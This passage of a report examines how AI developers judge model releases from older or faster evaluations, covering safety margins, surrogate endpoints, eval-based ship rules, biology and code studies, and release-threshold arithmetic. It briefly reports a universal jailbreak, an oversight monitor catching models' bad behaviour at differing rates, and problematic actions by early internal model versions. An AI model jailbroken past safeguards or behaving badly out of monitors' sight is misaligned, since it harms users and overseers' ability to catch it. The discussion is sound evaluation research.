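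The Code reduces some duties for a model that resembles one already assessed. Signatories normally have to bring in independent outside evaluators. Future of Life Institute notes exceptions for a model already shown to be comparably safe and for a company that cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, adds that companies need not publish summaries of the safety documents for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

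If a company has fully assessed its largest model and then releases a smaller one with the same training methods and safeguards, the result for the larger model is probably an upper limit on the danger from the smaller one. Assessing the smaller model first would not give the company an upper limit for the larger one.

A smaller model can still be more dangerous than a larger one in one respect. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the code's signatories must by default manage four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A small model with extra training in finding software flaws could be weaker than the large one overall but better at attacking computers. METR's template similarly lets a company argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing its *general* capabilities with those of a model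 it has already tested. The small model could pass that comparison despite its greater skill at cyberattacks.

### Safety margins

A result that has to remain valid for months needs a stricter limit than one used only for today's decision. Suppose the developer wants stronger safeguards once ability reaches L, and ability could grow by at most a factor of g before the next result. The model then has to score below L/g now. This lower limit is an *alert threshold*, and the distance between it and L is the *safety margin*.

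If ability doubles every d months and the next result arrives in t months, then

g = 2^(t/d)

METR measures a model's ability by the length of task it completes half the time. If that length doubles every four months, a two-month-old result understates current ability by a factor of 2^(2/4), or about 1.4, and a six-month-old result by 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 2 hours 42 minutes. On this trend, a comparable new model would manage tasks of about 3 hours 49 minutes two months later, and about 7 hours 38 minutes six months later.

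Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards before any of its models can do tasks that take a person 16 hours. The table lists the alert threshold for several waiting times and for a faster trend in which task length doubles every three months.

| Months until the next result | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Alert threshold | Growth, doubling every 3 months | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
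| 2 | 1.4 times | 11.3 hours | 1.6 times | 10.1 hours |
| 4 | 2.0 times | 8.0 hours | 2.5 times | 6.3 hours |
| 6 | 2.8 times | 5.7 hours | 4.0 times | 4.0 hours |
| 7 | 3.4 times | 4.8 hours | 5.0 times | 3.2 hours |

The waiting time has to include the time the next evaluation takes. Under version 2.2, Anthropic aimed to finish comprehensive testing and make the decision within about a month of a model reaching the "notably more capable" limit. A developer that starts testing every six months and takes a month to finish therefore needs the seven-month margin.

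Doubling times like these describe a trend across many models, and a single training run might not follow it. A model may improve little for weeks and then gain an ability quickly, or lose some skill when the developer trains it to refuse more requests. The formula therefore can't show how much two checkpoints of the same model differ. The trend also gives typical growth, but the margin has to cover the largest plausible growth. If the developer assumes a doubling time of four months and the true figure is three, its six-month alert threshold of 5.7 hours is too high, and a model just below it could reach almost 23 hours before the next result.

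Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, so that a model triggers the alert before it becomes dangerous. Under METR's template, companies publish two sets of scores. The "early warning thresholds" are scores below which the company is confident that a model has not reached the dangerous level. The "hazardous capability indicators" are its best estimate of how a model at that level would score. Outsiders can tell from the gap how much margin the company has left. Before training a leading model further, the company must also argue that the next round will not take the model past a dangerous level without the necessary safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument.

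A developer can build in a safety margin by testing for an easier ability than the one that concerns it. To rule out that a model could automate AI research, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that could not do a wide range of these tasks was still well short of replacing a researcher. Anthropic aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model could do them, and would then start testing for the full research threshold. A developer can also shorten the wait before the next evaluation. When a model came out just below a threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could allow less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until stronger safeguards were ready.

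It is hard to know how large the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, enough to cover a fourfold increase between tests with room to spare. The company later acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one subject to establish that buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions, because its methods did not let it judge with confidence how close a model was to the threshold. In October 2024 it dropped the figure and asked for informal forecasts of how further training would change the results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also calls for "appropriate safety margins", and gives the example of treating a model as over a threshold when the company could not rule this out.

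### When the released version is not the one testers saw

A result can be out of date before the testers report it. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max checkpoint changed during METR's tests, and the final one may have had a bug. If the bug held the model back, METR's figures would understate the corrected version's capabilities.

The final system can also be safer than the one testers saw. If OpenAI did fix the universal jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5, the institute's finding made the released system look weaker than it was. But the institute, which had tested the old safeguards thoroughly, could not properly test the fix, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word that it worked.

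Anthropic's published results for Mythos Preview come from the final snapshot unless it notes otherwise, so readers can match most results to the version that partners received. But Anthropic's staff had started using an early version weeks before. The system card describes a few problematic actions by early internal versions, and problems that Anthropic found in its safety processes after it began using the model. The decision to allow internal use concerned the early version, and a good result from the final snapshot could not show that the early version had been safe. When Anthropic gave staff access, it had only the 24-hour review to rely on.

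### The case for carrying results over

Developers justify using older results mainly by arguing that it allows better tests. A team that has to repeat every test every three months has less time to find better ways to draw out a model's abilities, and a rushed test can miss a danger that a careful one would find. Anthropic made this argument when it moved to a six-month interval. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the work on version 3.0, likewise argues that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety efforts. Under its current policy, Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together to avoid repetition.

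These arguments are persuasive when models change little between tests. But a careful six-month-old evaluation can be less useful than a rougher one from last week if the model has gained a new ability since the older one. annawang's proposed waiting period for each checkpoint would avoid this problem, but it would delay even minor updates by at least ten days.

Critics also object to how much discretion the newer rules give the developer. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He is criticizing the whole policy, but the point fits its rule on new models. Outsiders with access to the test results could have checked whether a model had passed the fourfold limit. It is easier to dispute whether a model is "significantly more capable", and the company that decides also benefits from a quick release.

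In 2024 Anthropic considered the risk from its missing buffer minimal, partly because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but it warned that it might need numerical predictions later. Mythos Preview was a larger jump than most earlier releases, and its gains were above the previous trend, so a margin based on typical past growth could have been too small. Anthropic saw early signs of the jump during training, so it ordered the 24-hour review. This was the first time it had required such a review before widespread internal use.

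## When a fast signal predicts the full result

A quick test or an older result helps with a release decision only if it predicts what the full evaluation would find. Medical researchers developed much of the theory for checking this, because trials that measure how many patients die can take years. They often use a proxy signal that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, which they call a *surrogate endpoint*.

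### A proxy that improved while deaths rose

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor for death from heart disease and notes that doctors often treated them with drugs. The researchers ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether suppressing the beats would help patients live longer.

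The researchers enrolled only patients whose extra beats had been suppressed by a drug, then randomly gave each patient the drug or a placebo. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch, a research digest for doctors. Disordered heart rhythms killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death doctors had hoped they would prevent.

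The extra beats were a warning sign, but a damaged heart can cause both extra beats and an early death, and a drug that removes the beats may leave the damage in place. Suppose 10% of untreated patients with many extra beats die within a year, compared with 4% of those with few. If the beats cause the difference, a drug that suppresses them could cut deaths from 10% to 4%. If the beats are only a sign of damage, deaths stay at 10%. If the drug also kills 3% of patients in some other way, deaths rise to about 13%. The untreated patients look the same in all three cases, so a doctor can't determine which one applies from the correlation between extra beats and deaths.

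AI developers can misjudge how helpful a model would be in a laboratory if they rely on a benchmark score. Models that answer more biology questions correctly may also be more helpful there, because larger models tend to be better at both. But if a developer trains a model on similar questions, its score could rise without the model becoming any more helpful.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four conditions:

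1. The treatment changes the outcome.
2. The treatment changes the surrogate.
3. The outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. Once the surrogate's value is known, knowing who received the treatment gives no further information about the outcome.

If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, the fourth condition is

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must therefore show up in the surrogate. CAST's proxy almost certainly did not meet this condition. The drugs reduced the extra heartbeats and still raised the death rate, so they must have harmed patients in a way that the heartbeat count did not capture.

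Few surrogates meet the fourth condition. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A surrogate can also meet all four conditions for one drug and fail them for another.

Meeting Prentice's conditions doesn't prove that improving the surrogate will improve the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the conditions don't account for causes shared by the surrogate and the outcome. This allows the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse.

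Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing whole trials instead of individual patients. For each past trial, they record how much the treatment changed the surrogate and the outcome. If treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more, a new treatment's effect on the surrogate can help predict its effect on the outcome. This relationship is called *trial-level surrogacy*, and measuring it requires results from many trials.

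### Applying the theory to AI systems

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify applies this approach to AI products. He treats each product change, such as a new prompt or model, as a trial. The surrogate is the change's effect on the score on an automated test, or eval, and the outcome is the change's effect on users, which the company would normally measure with an A/B test.

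His main example is an invented customer-support agent. The eval judges whether each reply solves the customer's problem within company policy. The outcome is the share of problems that stay solved for seven days without the customer coming back or needing a human. Schultzberg distinguishes four ways in which such an eval can be valid:

| Level | What the team compares | Question for the support agent |
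|---|---|---|
| Output | The eval's verdict and a person's verdict on the same reply | Does a person agree that this reply solves the problem? |
| Cross-system | Eval scores and human ratings of different models | Do people prefer the models with higher scores? |
| Unit | The proxy and the outcome for each user within one A/B test | Does the quality of the replies account for the change's whole effect on customers? |
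| Trial | The effects of many changes on the eval and on users | Do changes that raise the score more also solve more problems? |

Teams usually check the first two levels, but a release decision needs the fourth because the team has to predict the effect of a particular change.

Unit-level validity, which is Prentice's standard, doesn't guarantee trial-level validity. Schultzberg proves this with an artificial set of changes like these:

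| Change | Effect on the eval | Outcome gained per point on the eval | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Each change meets Prentice's conditions, since it affects the outcome only through the quality that the eval measures. But if the four changes are equally common, one that raises the eval by 2 points is as likely to harm users as to help them, and so is one that raises it by 1 point.

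Conversely, an eval can fail Prentice's fourth condition and still perfectly predict a change's effect on the outcome. This happens, for example, when each change has exactly the same effect on the eval as on the outcome, but the two measurements for each user contain separate random errors. The condition fails because a user's eval score is too noisy to account for the change's whole effect on that user.

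### The rule for ship, kill or test

To use Schultzberg's rule, a team needs a log of past changes with both an eval result and an A/B result for each. The team also chooses α, the largest risk of error it will accept. After running the eval on a new change, the team estimates the probability that the change would improve the outcome. It ships the change if that probability is at least 1 − α, drops it if the probability is at most α, and otherwise runs an A/B test.

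Schultzberg calculates these probabilities by assuming that the true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that both are bell-shaped and a straight line describes the relationship between them. When larger eval effects go with larger outcome effects, the smallest eval improvement that justifies shipping is

s* = μ_S + (z·√v − μ_Y) · A/Ω_SY

The symbols are:

- μ_S and μ_Y: the average true effects of past changes on the eval and on the outcome.
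- Ω_SY: the covariance of the two true effects, which is larger when they rise and fall together.
- A = Ω_SS + σ_S²: the variance of a measured eval effect. Ω_SS is the variance of the true eval effects, and σ_S is the standard error of the new eval result.
- v = Ω_YY − Ω_SY²/A: the variance left in the outcome effect once the eval result is known. Ω_YY is its variance beforehand.
- z: the number of standard deviations that matches the accepted risk, about 1.28 for α = 10%.

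The formula comes from a prediction. After an eval result of x, the expected effect on the outcome is

m(x) = μ_Y + (Ω_SY/A)(x − μ_S)

The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of √v. The probability that the true effect is zero or less is 10% when the prediction is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or m(x) = z·√v with z = 1.28. Solving that equation for x gives s*. Replacing z with −z gives the limit for killing a change.

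In the support-agent example, past changes raised the eval score by an average of 0.5 percentage points, with a variance of 4. They raised the share of problems solved by an average of 0.05 points, with a variance of 0.09. The true R² is 0.6, which means that a straight line based on the eval effects explains 60% of the variation in the outcome effects. This makes the covariance √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09), or about 0.465. The new eval result has a standard error of 1 point, so A is 5 and v is 0.0468. At a risk of 10%,

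s* = 0.5 + (1.28 × 0.216 − 0.05) × 5/0.465 ≈ 2.94

The team therefore ships changes that raise the eval by at least 2.94 points, rejects those that lower it by at least 3.02 points, and runs an A/B test on the rest. This settles about 20% of changes without a test, with 14% shipped and 6% rejected. The 10% risk applies to a change that raises the eval by exactly 2.94 points. About 5% of all the changes the team ships fail to improve the outcome.

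The rule is much less useful when the relationship is weak:

| True R² | Ship above | Changes shipped without a test | Changes killed without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% |

A more precise eval also lowers the shipping limit. With an R² of 0.6, halving the eval's standard error from 1 point to 0.5 lowers the limit to 2.36 points, while doubling it to 2 points raises the limit to 5.18.

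Schultzberg's rule tests whether a change is an improvement. A safety decision often depends instead on whether a model's ability exceeds a fixed level, but a developer could adapt the method by calculating the probability that the full evaluation would put the model above that level. The developer would still need past systems with both a fast and a slow result.

### How noise hides a useful signal

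The results in a team's log contain random error because the eval covers a limited number of tasks and each A/B test covers a limited number of users. This error makes the relationship between the true effects look weaker than it is.

In the support-agent example, the true eval effects have a variance of 4 and the measurement error adds 1, so 4/5 of the variation in the eval results is real. The A/B results have a true variance of 0.09 and an error variance of 0.09, so only half of their variation is real. A team that ignored the noise would calculate an R² of about

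0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

In this example, a team that relied on the measured R² of 0.24 might abandon a useful eval. To correct the figure, Schultzberg subtracts the known error variance from each measured variance. The covariance needs no correction as long as the errors in the eval and the A/B test are unrelated. The correction brings the R² back up to 0.6.

The correction can go wrong when the errors are related, for instance because both results come from the same user sessions. In simulations with a true R² of 0.6, errors with a correlation of 0.5 produced an estimate of 0.98. The team then shipped too many changes, and 11.6% of the shipped changes failed to improve the outcome, above the 10% limit. An AI developer could have this problem if it uses the same model outputs for its quick test and its slow evaluation.

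### When an AI judge favours one version

Many evals use a language model to grade answers. This is fast, but the grader may be more accurate on one version of a product than on another.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of good replies and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones. If it is equally accurate on both versions, every measured difference is 15% smaller than the true one, so a true improvement of 2.0 points appears as 1.7. This matters little because the proportion is the same for every change.

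Now suppose that 63% of the old version's replies are good and 65% of the new version's are. The judge still passes 90% of the old version's good replies, but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because it dislikes their style. The pass rates are:

- Old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
- New version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

A real gain of 2.0 points now looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Testing more replies would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by up to 3 points between versions, the true effect could be from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

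Schultzberg notes that language models favour their own text, which is one known cause of this bias. Switching to a new model could cause it even if small edits to a prompt do not. To correct the bias, a team can have people grade a sample of replies from both versions, then estimate how accurate the judge is on each version's replies.

The same problem could affect a safety comparison, such as OpenAI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged Astra about half as many times as Sol. This could happen even if both models behaved equally badly, if the monitor was half as likely to catch Astra's bad behaviour. OpenAI would have to check the monitor's accuracy on both models to rule this out.

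### When different kinds of change share one log

Most teams don't have hundreds of similar changes to learn from, so they may be tempted to combine prompt edits, new search tools and new models in one log. The combined data can show a relationship between the fast signal and the full result that doesn't exist for any one type of change.

Suppose a company has made many small edits and many major upgrades. The edits have an average effect of −3 on both the eval and the outcome, the upgrades have an average effect of +3 on both, and the effects within each group have a variance of 1. Within each group, the eval effect is unrelated to the outcome effect. But combining the groups produces an R² of 0.81, because the upgrades do better on both measures. The team can therefore use the eval to distinguish upgrades from edits, which it could already do, but the eval doesn't help it identify the better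 upgrades.

Schultzberg simulated two kinds of change, modelled on prompt edits and model swaps. The true R² was 0.72 for prompt edits, 0.02 for model swaps and 0.27 for the two combined. When he used the combined log to decide which model swaps to ship, with a 5% limit on mistaken releases, 10.6% of the shipped swaps failed to improve the outcome. A log of model swaps alone would have set the shipping threshold at 13.5 points and sent every swap to an A/B test.

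In Schultzberg's view, the extreme case of this error is validating a benchmark across very different models and then using it to judge small changes. A benchmark may correctly rank models released years apart because later models are better at almost everything. That doesn't show that it can detect whether this month's checkpoint is more dangerous than last month's.

### A trial with real headlines

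Schultzberg also tested his method on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of experiments in which a news website showed readers different headlines for the same article. He used 183 headline changes, each from a separate experiment. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

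The eval barely predicted clicks, with an R² of 0.023 after correction for noise. At a risk of 10%, a headline's rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale to justify shipping it without a test. The rule therefore sent all 183 changes to an A/B test. Measurement error wasn't the main problem, since 93% of the variation in the eval results and 74% of the variation in the click results was real.

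Schultzberg chose an eval that measured something different from the outcome. The result shows that a precise measurement can be a poor proxy, and that his rule fell back on full testing in this case. It doesn't show that AI judges predict clicks badly in general, because a clear headline may give readers less reason to click. The support-agent results come from invented data that fit his assumptions, so the rule has not yet been shown to work on real release decisions.

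### Biology benchmarks and laboratory work

A model's score on biology questions is an important proxy in AI safety for how much the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a large part of that link directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet without AI (76 people). Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

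The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added partway through. The researchers chose them for their scores on questions about virology, laboratory protocols and cloning. None had safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. According to Hong and colleagues, leading models already outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting.

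The strong benchmark results did not turn into a clear advantage in the laboratory:

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. The share of participants who reached a given step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the four main tasks.

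Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. Benchmark questions use expert language, and a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. For the cloning task, the models often produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants may also have used the models poorly, as 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

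But AI may still have helped. So few people completed the core sequence that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have lowered the success rate, left it unchanged or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case, because later models and better tools could help novices more.

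Expert forecasts, another fast signal, were also wrong. Specialists and skilled forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core sequence. They overestimated both rates and predicted a large benefit that did not appear in the trial.

If a developer had restricted these models because they beat experts on biology questions, the trial couldn't settle whether that was a false hold, since an effect near the top of the range might justify the restriction. The trial also provides only one comparison between benchmark and laboratory results. To learn whether a higher score predicts more help, researchers would need to repeat the trial with models of different ability.

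### Automated tests and human review of code

Researchers have more paired results for software, because people can review code in minutes or hours. Many coding benchmarks count a task as solved if the AI's code passes automated tests. A real project also needs code that other people can read and maintain.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automated tests with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and found none ready to use. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that passing code would need another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original programmers had taken for the whole task. These estimates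 were rough and based on very few submissions.

METR (2026) later ran a larger study on SWE-bench Verified, with code from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. For example, a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

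After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 points lower with maintainers than on automated tests. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Failing the tests was a much more reliable sign than passing them. When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed, the tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution for only one of 27 tasks. An automated test could therefore rule out most bad code but could not confirm that the remaining code was good.

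METR doesn't think the gap is a fixed limit on what the models can do. The models had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise code after feedback. Better instructions might also fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

For a release decision, the changes from one model to the next matter more than the average gap. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of its code that maintainers would accept hardly rose because much of the newly passing code failed on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only three more tasks than Opus 4, and its main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. A developer that looked only at test scores would have overestimated Opus 4's improvement and underestimated Sonnet 4.5's.

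### What a reliable proxy requires

**Comparable past cases.** The log has to contain systems like the one the developer is deciding about, and a hidden difference between them can lead to bad releases. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a fifth of the changes came from a group in which the eval predicted the outcome much less well. The estimated R² was nearly correct, at 0.34 against a true 0.33, but 26% of the shipped changes failed to improve the outcome, far above the 10% limit. A team can compare how well the eval predicts the outcome in each group it knows about, but this won't reveal a group it hasn't thought of.

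The log must also include systems that did badly on the quick test, or the team must correct for their absence. If a developer runs slow evaluations only on models that score high on the quick test, the usual correction for noise can remove too much variation. In Schultzberg's example, a true R² of 0.6 then appears as a perfect 1. This could easily happen to an AI developer that orders expert testing only when an automated test raises concern.

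A fast signal remains a reliable predictor only if its relationship to the full result is stable. METR's maintainer scores rose by about 9.6 points a year less than the test scores did. If this continued, a limit based on older models would be too generous to newer ones. The evidence is weak, because the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at release. In biology, the relationship could change in the other direction as novices learn to use AI better. A developer will notice such changes only if it still runs full evaluations on at least a random sample of the systems that pass the fast check.

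**Equal accuracy on old and new systems.** Human reviewers can be biased too. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of reviewers would accept new tests written by a person without asking for an explanation if the automated checks passed, but only 61.5% would if AI had written them. METR avoided this problem by not telling maintainers where the code came from. Developers can do the same when specialists compare a new model's answers with an older model's.

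A team needs enough past changes with both a fast signal and a full result to set a reliable release rule. Schultzberg simulated logs of different sizes with a 5% limit on mistaken releases. The resulting rule broke that limit for 20% of logs with 100 past changes, 13% with 200 and 6% with 400. The simulations assumed that all changes were comparable and that the model of their effects was correct, so a real team would probably need more past changes.

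Frontier developers have few models with both a fast signal and a full result. A company that released a new model every month and fully evaluated each one would need more than eight years to collect 100 such pairs, and the oldest models would be poor guides to the newest. Testing checkpoints too would produce pairs faster, but each would need its own slow evaluation, and checkpoints from one training run may be of little use for predicting results from the next. Developers could collect enough human reviews of code to estimate how well automated tests predict them. For laboratory work, Hong and colleagues' study was the largest public trial of its kind, and earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, so developers have to rely on a more direct argument. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through it.

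## Setting the threshold when errors and waiting both cost

A developer that knows how well its fast signal predicts the full result still has to decide how much risk justifies holding a release. That depends on how much harm a false pass would do compared with a false hold.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, given everything the developer knows so far. A false pass costs L, and holding a safe system until the full result arrives costs C. Releasing the system then costs pL on average, and holding it costs (1 − p)C. Holding is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C, or

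p > C/(C + L)

If C is 5 and L is 200, the limit is 5/205, or about 2.4%. The developer should hold a system that is 97% likely to be safe, because a false pass is 40 times as bad as a false hold.

The rule assumes that the full evaluation is always correct, so a hold prevents the whole loss. It also assumes that holding a dangerous system wastes nothing, since the developer would have had to restrict it anyway. Relaxing these assumptions makes little difference here. If the full evaluation missed 10% of dangerous systems, a hold would prevent only 90% of the loss and the limit would rise to 2.7%. If holding a dangerous system wasted 5, as holding a safe one does, the limit would be 5/200, or 2.5%.

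### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 checkpoints come up for a release decision, 5% of them are dangerous, and the fast signal has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |
| **Share dangerous** | **19%** | **0.65%** | **5%** |

The risk is well above the 2.4% limit for a flagged checkpoint and well below it for an unflagged one, so the developer should hold flagged checkpoints and release the rest. Four out of five holds will be mistakes, but those mistakes do much less harm than the false passes that holding prevents.

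Holding all 1,000 checkpoints would cost 950 × 5 = 4,750, or 4.75 per checkpoint. Releasing them all would cost 50 × 200 = 10,000, or 10 per checkpoint. The gate makes five false passes and 190 false holds, which together cost 1,950, or 1.95 per checkpoint.

The gate loses this advantage if it misses too many dangerous checkpoints. At a sensitivity of 62%, it would let 19 of them through, and the total loss would equal that of holding everything. An unflagged checkpoint would then have a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, which is exactly the limit. Below 62%, the developer should hold every checkpoint, flagged or not.

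The next table changes either the cost of a false pass or the base rate and keeps everything else the same.

| Cost of a false pass | Base rate | Holding limit | Hold all | Release all | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 20% | 4.75 | **1.00** | 1.05 |
| 200 | 5% | 2.4% | 4.75 | 10.00 | **1.95** |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.5% | **4.75** | 50.00 | 5.95 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 4.98 | **1.00** | 1.10 |
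| 200 | 20% | 2.4% | **4.00** | 40.00 | 4.80 |

At a base rate of 5%, the gate has the lowest total expected loss for any L between about 21 and 760. The developer therefore needs only enough confidence that L lies in that range, not a precise figure. With L at 200, the gate remains the best choice for base rates between about 0.6% and 17%.

A faster full evaluation can also make the gate unnecessary. If the loss from waiting were 1 instead of 5, holding every checkpoint would result in a loss of 0.95 per checkpoint, compared with 1.19 for the gate.

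### Turning a test result into a decision

Many signals are scores, so the developer also has to choose which scores count as a flag. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg sets that cut-off from an accepted risk of error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives it from costs instead. If b is the base rate, a result justifies release when

P(result | dangerous) / P(result | safe) ≤ (C/L) × (1 − b)/b

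The left-hand side is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the result is from a dangerous system than from a safe one. In the example, the right-hand side is (5/200) × (0.95/0.05), or 0.475. A flag has a ratio of 0.90/0.20 = 4.5, so the developer should hold. A result without a flag has a ratio of 0.10/0.80 = 0.125, so the developer can release. A result equally likely from both kinds of system has a ratio of 1 and leaves the risk at 5%, so the developer should still hold.

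### What a clean test can rule out

A test that finds no failures may seem like strong evidence of safety, but it depends on how many trials the developer ran. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about

3/n

at 95% confidence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes such bounds as classical and notes that very small failure rates take very many trials to demonstrate.

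Kaur applies the bound to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model answers none of them harmfully, its true failure rate on such requests could still be 0.57%. At that rate, a service receiving 10 million such requests would produce about 57,000 harmful answers.

Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
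|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A short test therefore detects common failures well but is nearly useless for rare ones. Suppose a dangerous checkpoint in the worked example fails once in 1,000 requests and a safe one once in 2,000. A clean run of 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which lowers the probability of danger only from 5% to 3.9%. The developer would still have to hold the checkpoint, and would need about 1,490 clean prompts to release it. If both failure rates were 100 times lower, the developer would need about 149,000.

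These figures assume independent trials. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A common correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound nearly doubles to about 1.1%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide.

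Testing safeguards separately doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose a model's refusals and an outside filter each pass 1,000 tests without a failure, which puts an upper bound of 0.3% on each one's failure rate. Multiplying the two bounds gives about one in 110,000, but this is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and a cleverly worded request might get past both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a bound that doesn't assume independence. Under that bound, the 2,000 separate tests show no more than 2,000 clean tests of the whole system would, which is a failure rate below about 0.15%.

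Skilled red-teaming can provide much more evidence per trial. Kaur gives the invented example of a campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.90, or 0.11, which provides about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts at a failure rate of one in 1,000. One failed campaign would be enough to release a checkpoint in the worked example. But if the red-teamers also succeeded against 85% of safe models, a failed campaign would have a ratio of 0.67 and the developer would have to hold the release.

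This method requires the developer to know how often the campaign succeeds against a model known to be dangerous, and Kaur found that laboratories almost never publish that figure. An expert's 100 requests also count as only one trial if each is adapted to the previous answer.

### Why repeated checks increase errors

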